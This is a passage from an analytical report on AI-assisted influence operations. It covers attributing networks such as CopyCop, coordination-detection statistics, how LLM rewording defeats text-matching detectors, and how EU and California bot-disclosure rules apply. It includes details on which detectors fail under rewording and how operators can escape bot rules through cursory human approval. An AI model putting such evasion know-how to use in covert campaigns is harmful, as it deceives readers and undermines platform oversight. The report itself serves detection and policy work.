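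None of this identifies the operator. Icard and colleagues built their collection from sites that Recorded Future and VIGINUM, a French government agency, had already attributed to the network. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) gives the reasoning, which depends on servers and domain names:

1. Thirty-five sites aimed at American readers had the same registration date and almost certainly shared a server.
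2. That server also hosted part of a fake fact-checking site called Truefact.
3. Another part of Truefact was at a Russian address that almost certainly hosts personal projects of John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow.
4. *The Washington Post* and the US Treasury had separately linked Dougan to a Moscow think tank and to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

In May 2024, Recorded Future (2024) described a dispute about who ran some of the network's early sites. *The New York Times* linked them to remnants of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll factory" known for interfering in US elections. Recorded Future found little evidence for that link. Dougan claimed to own the domains and denied that the sites belonged to a Russian operation. The wording of the articles could not have settled the dispute, because it would be compatible with all three positions.

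### Linking accounts that behave alike

Coordination detection looks for accounts that belong together, so that identifying the operator of one account also helps identify who runs the others. Most methods have four steps:

1. Choose a kind of match, such as the same link, similar wording, or posts within two minutes of each other.
2. Count the matches between each pair of accounts, adjusting for how much they post.
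3. Link the pairs that match more often than expected.
4. Look for clusters of linked accounts.

A common adjustment is to divide the number of matches by √(n₁n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the two accounts' post counts. Two news channels with 400 posts each and 20 matches score 0.05, while two small accounts with 25 posts each and 10 matches score 0.40. Without the adjustment, the news channels would look more suspicious, though they may only be covering the same events.

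The hardest part is deciding how many matches to expect by chance. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, compared four definitions of chance on 26 known operations and seven kinds of action, such as sharing a link or reposting a post. Under the simplest definition, which lets each action happen at any time during the study period, 84% of the networks they examined held a signal strong enough for fast methods to detect. The figure fell to 36% under a stricter definition that also treats the rush to share a popular item as chance.

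A cluster is weak evidence on its own. Under all four definitions, the search found a group denser than expected by chance in almost every network, whether or not the group was the operation. When Iannucci and colleagues combined the seven kinds of action, a median of only 4% to 22% of the accounts in the group belonged to the operation, depending on the definition.

Small operations are especially hard to find. Iannucci and colleagues score each pair of accounts as −ln p − 1, where p is the probability that chance would produce matches at least as close in time, so unrelated pairs average zero. Their fast tests can detect a small group of k accounts among n only if the group's average score exceeds about √n/(k − 1). Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 50 needs an average of 2.0, or a typical p of about 0.05. A group of 10 needs 11.1, or a typical p of about 1 in 180,000.

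### Which links survive rewording

Language models weaken these methods by making it easy to word every message differently. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) measured the effect by adding artificial campaigns to real data, so that the channels in each campaign were known. The real data were 1.07 million messages published by 195 public Telegram channels between March and August 2025, a period chosen to cover the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran. Each campaign had 5 to 20 channels that mixed ordinary posts with posts promoting a fictional story. The table gives the AUC of five detectors for campaigns of ten channels.

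| Campaign | Identical text | Shared link | Synchronized timing | Similar wording | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text and link, posted together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, posted together | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| As above, half in Russian | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
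| Reworded, vague story, one campaign post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Same, but each channel keeps its own voice | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Similarity of meaning is the most durable link. The detector uses a model that handles both English and Russian to compare posts, so it can match a post with its translation. It found every campaign that published four campaign posts per channel per day.

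The results in the last two rows are weaker than they look. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis ranked the channels by suspicion, the top ten included on average one channel from the first of these campaigns and 0.3 from the second. Catching eight of the second campaign's ten channels meant wrongly flagging 16.6% of the ordinary channels, or about 32 false alarms if all 195 were active. The false alarms were also unevenly spread. They included about 30% of the channels with alternative views on geopolitics, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones.

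Repetition within one channel isn't coordination either. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) found that posts from Rybar, a Russian channel, were more similar to one another than posts from most sources were, but that Rybar had the lowest combined coordination score of any Telegram source in all six periods studied.

TeleTwin is a simulation of the same Telegram channels, in which a language model plays 100 of them. Its daily volume of posts about the conflict followed the real volume fairly closely (correlation 0.86), but it failed as a setting for testing detectors. The meaning detector's AUC fell to about 0.6 because ordinary simulated channels were about 40 times more similar to one another than real ones. Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that real platforms could move in this direction as more people write with language models. Some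 simulated channels also began repeating a campaign's story after seeing it, and the detector flagged many of them as members of the campaign.

The campaigns were also simpler than most hybrid operations. One model wrote every campaign post, and the channels had only two weeks of history. It is unknown how the detectors would handle a group in which people write some posts and a model writes the rest.

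### Recognizing accounts by their sequence of actions

*Beyond Content* tests whether the order of an account's actions can reveal an influence operation without using links to other accounts. It uses Reddit data from 2015 to 2018. Reddit had named 944 accounts that it suspected of links to the Internet Research Agency, but 797 had no visible activity left. The researchers kept the 99 with at least ten interactions and compared them with 11,965 ordinary users.

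The researchers turned each account's history into a table of 12 situations by 6 possible actions. If a user received 20 disagreeing replies and answered 15 of them by disagreeing, the entry for that situation and action is 0.75. They also used two machine-learning methods to estimate the tables, and trained a classifier on the tables. The best version had a median macro-F1 of 94.9%, compared with 91.2% for a classifier that used the text of the posts. With only three actions per account, the classifier using the simplest tables still reached 91.4%, while the text classifier fell to 74.2%.

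These scores come from tests with equal numbers of ordinary users and Russian accounts. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary users and caught 95% of the Russian accounts, running it on all 12,064 users would flag about 598 ordinary users and 94 Russian accounts. All the Russian accounts were linked to one organization, so the classifier learned to recognize accounts that act like that organization's. *Beyond Content* doesn't test whether it could tell one operator from another.

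The data end in 2018, so there is no direct evidence that the method works when a language model chooses the actions. It might, since an operator who wants attention could instruct a model to open new threads, as many of the Russian accounts did. But the Russian accounts were also recognizable because they rarely replied to other users. Language models make replying much less work, and the operation that ran more than 100 accounts with Claude spent much of its effort responding to strangers.

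The three accounts that the classifier consistently missed were mostly repliers, and replies made up 77.5% of one account's actions. Reddit may have wrongly listed these accounts, or their owners may have used them as ordinary personal profiles. Model-run accounts could therefore be among the hardest to recognize. If models also have their own habits of action, a classifier could mistake two operators using the same model for one, or one operator who switched models for two.

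### What a provider's records add

A model provider has evidence that outsiders lack, such as the language of the prompts, how users connect, and the documents they upload. OpenAI used all three for the two Chinese clusters it described in June 2026. Users in both clusters wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. These clues point to a country at best, and anyone can write prompts in a second language.

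OpenAI learned more from the content of the work. The Data Center Bandwagon users had ChatGPT edit their work reports and uploaded another that described their strategy. OpenAI concluded that they probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. The Tech and Tariffs users asked for risk assessments of protests, petitions and police incidents, using vocabulary typical of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for. OpenAI had similar access to both groups' records, so the level of detail it could learn depended on what the users entered.

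Marketing material can also help identify an operator. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that one Chinese operation used ChatGPT to write material promoting its work. Such material suggests that the operator is seeking customers.

OpenAI also used coordination evidence to extend its findings to accounts that had posted none of its models' text. One group of X accounts falsely claimed that their ChatGPT data had been stolen. Some of them reposted the Tech and Tariffs accounts, and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours. OpenAI judged that the two groups probably belonged to one network. Accounts from an older operation, Nine-emdash Line, had shared some of the same images, but OpenAI called that overlap insufficient to establish a link.

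Providers often attribute accounts only to a country. OpenAI described the cases in its June 2025 report as "likely" Chinese, "apparently" from the Philippines or "potentially linked" with Russia and Iran.

### Has the degree of automation ever helped?

Arguably, heavy automation leaves more evidence. An operator who has a model write posts, replies and internal reports gives the provider a detailed record of the operation. Running a model privately can also leave traces. In March 2025, a login page for software used to chat with self-hosted models appeared on one of Dougan's domains. Cyber Security News' *Russian Fake-News Network CopyCop Added 200+ New Websites* reproduces a script for running such models, which Dougan had shown on French television.

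In these examples, however, the useful evidence was the content of a report or the owner of a domain, and it would not have mattered whether the AI share was 60% or 90%. The CopyCop case comes close to testing this directly. After the operation was exposed in 2024, Recorded Future (2024) found fewer traces of AI in CopyCop's articles but did not change its attribution. Recorded Future also argued that AI-generated content makes attribution harder because it helps operators hide where a story came from.

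The division of labor between people and models doesn't distinguish operators well either. OpenAI's reports on Sneer Review, a Chinese operation, and Bogus Bylines, an Iranian one, both describe a model drafting, translating and writing reports, and both leave the same three other stages unknown. A single operator can also use several levels of automation at once. CopyCop combined mass-produced AI articles with targeted stories that Dougan and the think tank probably prepared themselves.

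Autonomy is even less useful for identifying the operator, because a single post doesn't reveal how autonomously it was written. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) conjectures that this limit applies to every agent that people can instruct privately. Large groups of agents can still differ in autonomy, but knowing that one group is more closely directed than another doesn't show who directs it.

Even an accurate measurement of how automated an account is would be weak evidence of who operates it. Suppose two operators are equally likely to run an account, and the AI share is above 90% in 60% of the first operator's accounts and 40% of the second's. Finding a share above 90% would raise the probability that the first operator runs the account from 50% to 60%. If the account's sign-in email had been used for 50% of the first operator's accounts and 1% of the second's, finding that address alone would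 raise the probability from 50% to 98%.

A simultaneous change in automation across accounts may reveal more about who runs them than the level of automation does. When OpenAI banned the A2Z users, the accounts it had connected to them stopped posting for many weeks. If dozens of seemingly unrelated accounts went silent on the day a provider banned one customer, that would be good evidence that they shared an operator. The analyst would need the date of the ban from the provider and would have to rule out a platform outage or a wave of suspensions.

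## Whether bot-or-human rules still work

Most rules about automated accounts apply regardless of who runs the account, and depend on whether it counts as a bot or its text counts as AI-generated. Both are hard to determine when an account is partly automated. Three accounts show where the rules give a clear result. All three post about the plan to cut the 14 bus in the weeks before a local election and have readers in California and the EU.

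- The automatic account runs by itself. Software finds people discussing the bus, a model writes replies, and the software posts them.
- The approved account posts replies that a model drafted. A campaign worker looks at each draft and clicks to publish it.
- The polished account belongs to the woman whose mother takes the bus. She writes her own posts and asks a chatbot to tidy them.

### California's "substantially all"

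California passed its bot disclosure law in September 2018, and it took effect on July 1, 2019. The law defines a bot as an automated account where "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" are not the result of a person, according to Rubin, Sampson and Van Eecke in *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions*. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, using a bot is unlawful only if the user intends to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable.

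The automatic account is clearly a bot under this definition, and the polished account is not. The approved account's status depends on whether a click makes a post "the result of a person". The worker's click caused the reply to appear, but the model wrote all of it, and the definition doesn't settle which of these matters.

The statute also gives no number for "substantially all", so the old complaint that nobody has fixed the threshold for a cyborg applies here too. Suppose a man writes 100 posts in a month while a model chooses 900 posts for his account to like. Software accounts for 90% of the account's actions but none of its posts. The account might be a bot under the statute if likes and posts count together, but it certainly isn't if only posts count.

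Because the law applies only to sales and votes, it leaves out a lot of influence work. The A2Z comments praising Azerbaijan, for example, would be hard to tie to a purchase or an election. The law also doesn't cover an operation whose staff type every word, however many fake names they use.

An amendment introduced in 2025 would have changed part of the definition, describing a bot as an automated account or application that a reasonable person could believe is human, according to AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025). It kept the "substantially all" test, so it would not have settled how to classify the approved account. A committee held the bill on August 29, 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), and AGORA still listed it as not enacted in April 2026.

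### Three separate tests in the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets out four transparency duties. Three of them can affect a social media account, and each of the three depends on a different fact about how the account works. These distinctions are finer than the division between humans and bots that Kunst and colleagues describe as the basis of the Act in their February 2026 paper on AI-written campaign captions. The European Commission explains how it interprets the duties in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

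Article 50(1) is closest to a bot rule. The provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people must design it to tell them they are dealing with an AI. The Commission lists AI bots on social networks as an example, so the automatic account is covered. The Commission also expects AI agents to disclose whom they act for. The duty to disclose doesn't apply to the approved account if a person has properly reviewed the reply and sends it as the main participant in the conversation. The possibility of human review isn't enough, so software that publishes a draft after ten minutes unless somebody objects would still have to disclose.

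The duty is on the provider, which the Act defines as whoever develops the system and puts it into service "under their own name or trademark". This definition clearly fits a company that builds a customer service bot. It is an awkward fit for someone who secretly connects a model to fake accounts, because they use no name, and they might not comply anyway.

The marking rule in Article 50(2) depends on how much a model changed the text. Providers must put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated or AI-manipulated content, except when the system does standard editing or doesn't change the substance. The Commission's examples of exempt changes include grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and translation. Summaries need a mark, and so do rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning. The woman's polished post should be exempt. The other two accounts post text that needs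 a mark, and the campaign worker's approval makes no difference because it doesn't change how the text was produced.

This legal test can give a very different result from the technical measures of editing. Because translation is exempt, a post that the woman wrote in Russian and had a chatbot translate would need no mark, even though its edit ratio would be close to 1.

The marks could help researchers, since providers must also supply a way to detect them. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the EU's code of practice guarantees independent researchers, fact-checkers and others free access to detection, without volume limits. Outsiders could then learn that a model produced a post without using a statistical detector. But Kunst and colleagues point out that small changes of wording can destroy a mark hidden in text, and that people can run open models that add none. A missing mark would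 therefore be weak evidence about who wrote a post.

Under Article 50(4), anyone who uses AI professionally to produce text that informs the public on matters of public interest must label it visibly. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and someone also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Kunst and colleagues argued that this exception lets a campaign escape the duty by passing AI text through light human editing. The European Commission's guidelines, published five months later, make that much harder. They define review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, including at least a check of the facts. Cursory approval doesn't count, so the campaign worker who clicks through drafts would have to label them. The exception also no longer applies if a model makes substantive changes after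 the person has signed off.

The responsibility condition may matter more for influence operations. The Commission expects the identity and contact details of the responsible person or organization to be easy for the public to find. An operation that hides who is behind it can't meet this condition, even if a skilled editor checks every sentence.

The duty to label doesn't apply to purely personal, non-professional use, so the woman could have a chatbot write all her posts about the bus without labeling them. The exemption would not cover a paid operator or someone acting on behalf of an organization that uses AI professionally.

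AI systems that exist solely for scientific research are also excluded. The Commission gives the example of a study testing whether people can tell an AI from a human in spoken conversation, where researchers would not have to tell participants whether they were talking to an AI. A team repeating the University of Zurich's Reddit experiment inside the EU might therefore argue that the duty to disclose doesn't apply, though ethical standards for research still would apply.

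### Dates, enforcement and the code of practice

Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. The only delay was to the requirement for machine-readable marks, and it covered only systems already on the market by that date. Their providers had until December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on July 27, introduced the delay, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports. Whether text needs a visible label depends on its publication date, so a campaign that drafted posts in July and scheduled them for September was not exempt.

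National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 50 doesn't require a platform that only hosts a post to label it. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They will apply only once they are formally adopted in all the EU's languages, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026).

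The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its first draft would have required signatories to classify text as "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted", but Freshfields reports that the final version dropped this requirement. Graded labels are now optional. The code offers an EU icon in three variants, which eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* describes as fully AI-generated, partially modified and a basic AI marker.

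Signatories also promise to have policies for human review and to ensure that somebody holds editorial responsibility, according to Munch (2026) in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. About 190 organizations had signed by July 31, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*. The code should make honest publishers more consistent, but covert operators have no reason to sign it.

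### What platforms label

Platforms often revise their rules, but the main designs were clear by 2025. X offered a label for automated accounts that showed which account managed them, and Bluesky let operators mark their own accounts as bots. These labels suit the automatic account but would be wrong for the woman's. They give little guidance on the approved account, where a person decides whether to publish but may contribute nothing else.

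TikTok required labels on realistic AI-generated images, audio and video, and Meta required users to disclose realistic AI-generated video and audio. Neither rule covered ordinary text posts, so all three bus accounts could publish them without a label.

After the Zurich experiment, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced in May 2025 that the site would use outside services to confirm that some users were human. The approved and polished accounts would pass such a check, and so would the automatic account if its owner completed the check once and then let the software take over.

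Meta's rule against coordinated inauthentic behavior doesn't depend on automation. Kunst and colleagues trace it to a 2018 description of groups that mislead others about their identity or activities. They cite Rogers and Righetti's finding that Meta has since narrowed its focus from people and organizations in general to adversarial "threat actors". The rule is unlikely to cover a domestic campaign whose supporters use their own names.

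| Rule | Automatic account | Approved account | Polished account |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | A bot, and liable if it secretly tries to sway the vote | Unclear | Not a bot |
| Article 50(1): tell people they are dealing with an AI | Applies | Applies unless the worker properly reviews and sends each reply | Does not apply |
| Article 50(2): machine-readable mark | Applies | Applies | Exempt as minor editing |
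| Article 50(4): visible label on public-interest text | Applies | Applies unless review is substantive and someone is publicly responsible | Does not apply to personal use |
| X and Bluesky labels for automated accounts | Suitable | Unclear | Not suitable |
| Meta's rule on coordinated inauthentic behavior | Depends on fake accounts and coordination | Depends on fake accounts and coordination | Depends on fake accounts and coordination |

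Meta's rule depends on facts unrelated to automation. Under the other rules, the only uncertain case is the approved account, where a person approves each draft. Its status under California's law and the labels on X and Bluesky depends on whether clicking to approve counts as a person's action. Under Article 50(1) and 50(4), the result depends largely on how carefully someone read each draft, which a platform usually can't observe.

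### Cyborg propaganda

Kunst and colleagues use the term "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which many verified people post messages that a central system generated. Unlike the owners of hybrid accounts, these people may automate nothing themselves, because the automation happens before the text reaches them.

Software monitors social media and alerts the organizers to a topic, who then issue an instruction, such as to oppose a tax bill. Supporters receive tailored captions in a notification and publish them with a couple of taps. The system then measures which captions did well and adjusts the next instruction.

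Companies already sell parts of this. Act.IL, an app that organized supporters of Israel, operated until 2022, before AI captions were common. Kunst and colleagues cite investigative reporting that found LogiVote, a product that writes unique comments for users to post, has clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. They also cite leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese firm, which describe a system that profiles political targets and generates content at scale, and its use against Hong Kong's 2020 protest movement and in Taiwan's 2024 election. For products such as Greenfly, the paper relies on marketing material, which it treats as evidence of what the companies offer, not of how campaigns have used the products. It is unknown how common the full system is.

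When a campaign notifies supporters to post centrally written AI captions, each account passes bot-or-human tests because a person does everything those tests examine. The owner can show identification, logs in from her own phone and posts when she normally uses it. If she publishes 99 posts of her own and one campaign caption in a month, her AI share is 1%. Five thousand supporters like her would still put 5,000 centrally written messages online within minutes of a notification.

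Even if a campaign's accounts pass a humanness test, an analysis of meaning and timing across accounts could still detect a sudden wave of posts making the same argument. Kunst and colleagues may also overstate how well models copy personal style, since many imitations failed in the impersonation tests described earlier. Interpreting a wave of similar posts is harder than detecting it, because real supporters also react to the same news at the same time.

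The paper argues that the captions deceive readers by hiding their source. Readers believe that thousands of neighbors independently reached the same view, when one organizer chose it for them. An "AI-assisted" label on every caption wouldn't correct that belief, and readers would be just as deceived if a human copywriter had written all 5,000 captions.

### Registering the organizers

Kunst and colleagues therefore want to regulate the systems that coordinate supporters, which they call hubs. Their main proposal is that a hub should register like a US political action committee and disclose its funding and aims if it meets three conditions:

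1. It generates, largely drafts or algorithmically selects what users post.
2. It ties users to a central instruction that sets content and timing.
3. A political actor pays it for this.

This test is adapted from the rules that US election regulators use to decide whether outside spending is coordinated with a campaign. It doesn't require an estimate of anyone's AI share, since investigators could examine contracts, payments and the app itself.

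Another proposal is for platforms to give researchers data on timing, account relationships and clusters of similar content. The EU's Digital Services Act already provides for access to platform data, and a portal for requests opened in October 2025, but platforms have delayed or refused some requests. A further proposal would penalize platforms whose recommendation systems promote this material without regard to signs of coordination.

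The rules could burden ordinary campaigning. Unions, charities and parties have long asked members to share a message on a given day, and have often supplied the wording. Suppose a small housing charity pays a company to run an app that drafts posts for its members. If the charity counts as a political actor, the company would meet all three conditions. The burden would fall on the company rather than the members, which is an important protection, but the company could pass the cost on to the charity by raising its prices.

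The payment condition could also exclude the most worrying cases. A foreign government that built its own app and gave it away wouldn't receive money from a political actor, and neither would a wealthy donor who ran one as a hobby. Dropping the condition would cover both cases, but it would also bring in more volunteer projects.

Kunst and colleagues also take seriously a complaint from people who write with AI help. Rules that require proof of unaided writing, for example by recording keystrokes or blocking pasted text, would penalize people writing in a second language and people with disabilities, and could leave only unaided writers with full visibility. The paper also considers limiting how fast users can approve AI-written posts, with allowances for people who depend on AI tools, but this would do little about a supporter who posts one caption a day.

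Its defenders could also say that the technology lets people pool their influence, as a union does, and gives good arguments to those who struggle to write them. Kunst and colleagues accept this in principle if four conditions hold: poor groups can get the same tools as rich ones, participants can see who is giving the instructions and why, users can substantially change the text, and the organizer is identifiable. They conclude that commercial hubs fail all four. Their conclusion is too strong on the third condition, because they acknowledge that users can edit captions but don't measure how often users do so.

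### What the binary label still does well

People understand the label "bot", and an honest operator can comply by adding one line to a profile. The Twitter account that imitates Big Ben would lose nothing by doing so. A rule that required operators to calculate an AI share would be harder to follow, and different measures would give different shares for the same account.

People who reply to a stranger want to know whether a person will read the reply, and a yes-or-no label also suits that question. Nobody will read a reply to the automatic account, but the woman who uses a chatbot to polish her posts will read the replies she gets. Article 50(1) similarly aims to let people decide how much to trust an interaction.

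Bulk automation still exists. The four-account bot farm on Moltbook, for example, posted comments far faster than one person could have read them. For accounts like these, posting speed is strong evidence of automation, and a bot label is accurate.

A high threshold also makes a vague boundary less harmful. "Substantially all" excludes most people who use AI tools occasionally, so the uncertain cases are mainly heavily automated accounts rather than ordinary writers. A lawmaker might reasonably accept that some hybrid accounts escape the rule in return for leaving occasional users alone.

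### What one click changes

Bot-or-human rules are weak because an operator can move an account from one category to the other with very little work. Suppose an automatic account publishes 200 replies a day. If a worker spends two seconds approving each, the work takes under seven minutes, and the operator can argue that every post now comes from a person. Readers still see the same replies from the same invented persona. The EU's guidelines improve the definition by rejecting this kind of approval, but they don't give authorities a way to check how long the worker looked at each reply.

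The bot-or-human label also doesn't capture the harm in many influence operations. The International Burke Institute would have misled readers about who was behind its copied articles even if no model had been involved, and a troll farm can employ people to type everything. Readers in both cases are mistaken about who is behind the posts and why, and learning whether software published them wouldn't correct that. Conversely, an account that openly posts automatic flood warnings may be entirely automated and useful.

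Supporters of bot-or-human rules can fairly reply that California's statute is narrow by design and was never meant to deal with all deception. That defense is weaker when a platform or legislator presents bot labels as the answer to influence operations. Readers might then take a missing label as evidence that an account belongs to an independent person, and give it credibility it hasn't earned.

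### Alternatives and the accuracy they need

Any replacement for bot-or-human rules would require someone to establish the facts it relies on. Voluntary disclosure needs no detector, but dishonest operators won't disclose, so accurate detection matters for enforcement.

Suppose a platform using the existing bot label has a million accounts, of which 2% are fully automatic, and it finds 95% of those. If it wants 95% of the labels it applies to be right, it can wrongly label only about 1,000 of the other 980,000 accounts, a false positive rate of 0.1%. At a rate of 1%, a third of its labels would be wrong. Evidence such as comments posted a fraction of a second apart could plausibly meet the 0.1% standard for very active accounts. Text detectors fall well short of it on short posts, and they measure whether a model wrote the text, not whether the account is fully automatic.

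Graded disclosure would replace the single label with several, such as "AI-written", "AI-edited" and "human", which would describe the polished account more fairly. To label single posts, though, the platform would have to tell light polishing from heavy rewriting in a 40-word text, which no current method does reliably. Whole accounts are easier to label. If each label covered a band of 25 percentage points, an estimate from 200 posts might be precise enough, but a wrong assumption about the detector's error rates could still put an account in the wrong band. Graded labels are more useful when they are voluntary, like the EU's optional icon, than when a rule with penalties requires them.

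Rules on deception and coordination don't require measuring automation. The platform has to show that accounts share a controller and conceal it, using sign-in records, payments and shared infrastructure as well as behavior. It still needs high accuracy, because breaking these rules usually leads to removal. If a platform is 95% sure about each of 20 accounts and removes them all, it should expect to remove one innocent person on average, and if the errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of removing at least one. Similar wording or timing is enough to start an investigation but shouldn't decide the outcome.

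Personhood credentials would prove that an account holder is a real person without revealing which person. An issuer, perhaps a government office, would check each applicant and give them one credential. A platform could then limit how many accounts one credential supports. This would hinder the operation that used Claude to run more than 100 personas, because it would need many other people's credentials.

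The accuracy problem moves to the issuer, which must avoid giving one person several credentials and avoid turning away people who qualify. If 50 million people applied and the issuer wrongly refused 0.1% of them, 50,000 real people would lose access to anything that required a credential. People can also rent out their credentials. Kunst and colleagues mention RentAHuman.ai, a site where people take on tasks that AI systems direct and pay for, as a sign that a market for credentials is possible.

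A credential wouldn't distinguish the three bus accounts, because a real person could hold one for each account. It would also certify every participant in a cyborg propaganda campaign. If platforms asked for fresh proof before each post, they would only confirm that someone was present to approve it.

| Rule | What somebody must establish | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bot label | That no person acts each time | About 1 false label per 1,000 ordinary accounts, if 2% of accounts are bots |
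| Graded label on each post | How far a model changed a short text | Beyond current methods |
| Graded label on each account | The AI share, to within about 12 points | Possible only with error rates measured on similar text |
| Ban on deceptive coordination | Shared control and concealment | Enough to justify removing each account individually |
| Personhood credential | That the holder is real and has only one | Very few wrongful refusals or duplicates |
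| Registration of hubs | Who drafts, who instructs and who pays | Documentary proof, with no estimate of automation |

These rules can operate together, and the ban on deceptive coordination should be the main rule for influence operations. It covers the troll farm with human typists, the automated account with a false name and the campaign worker who approves drafts for an invented persona. It doesn't apply to the woman and her chatbot. A bot label is still useful for conversations in which no person is taking part.
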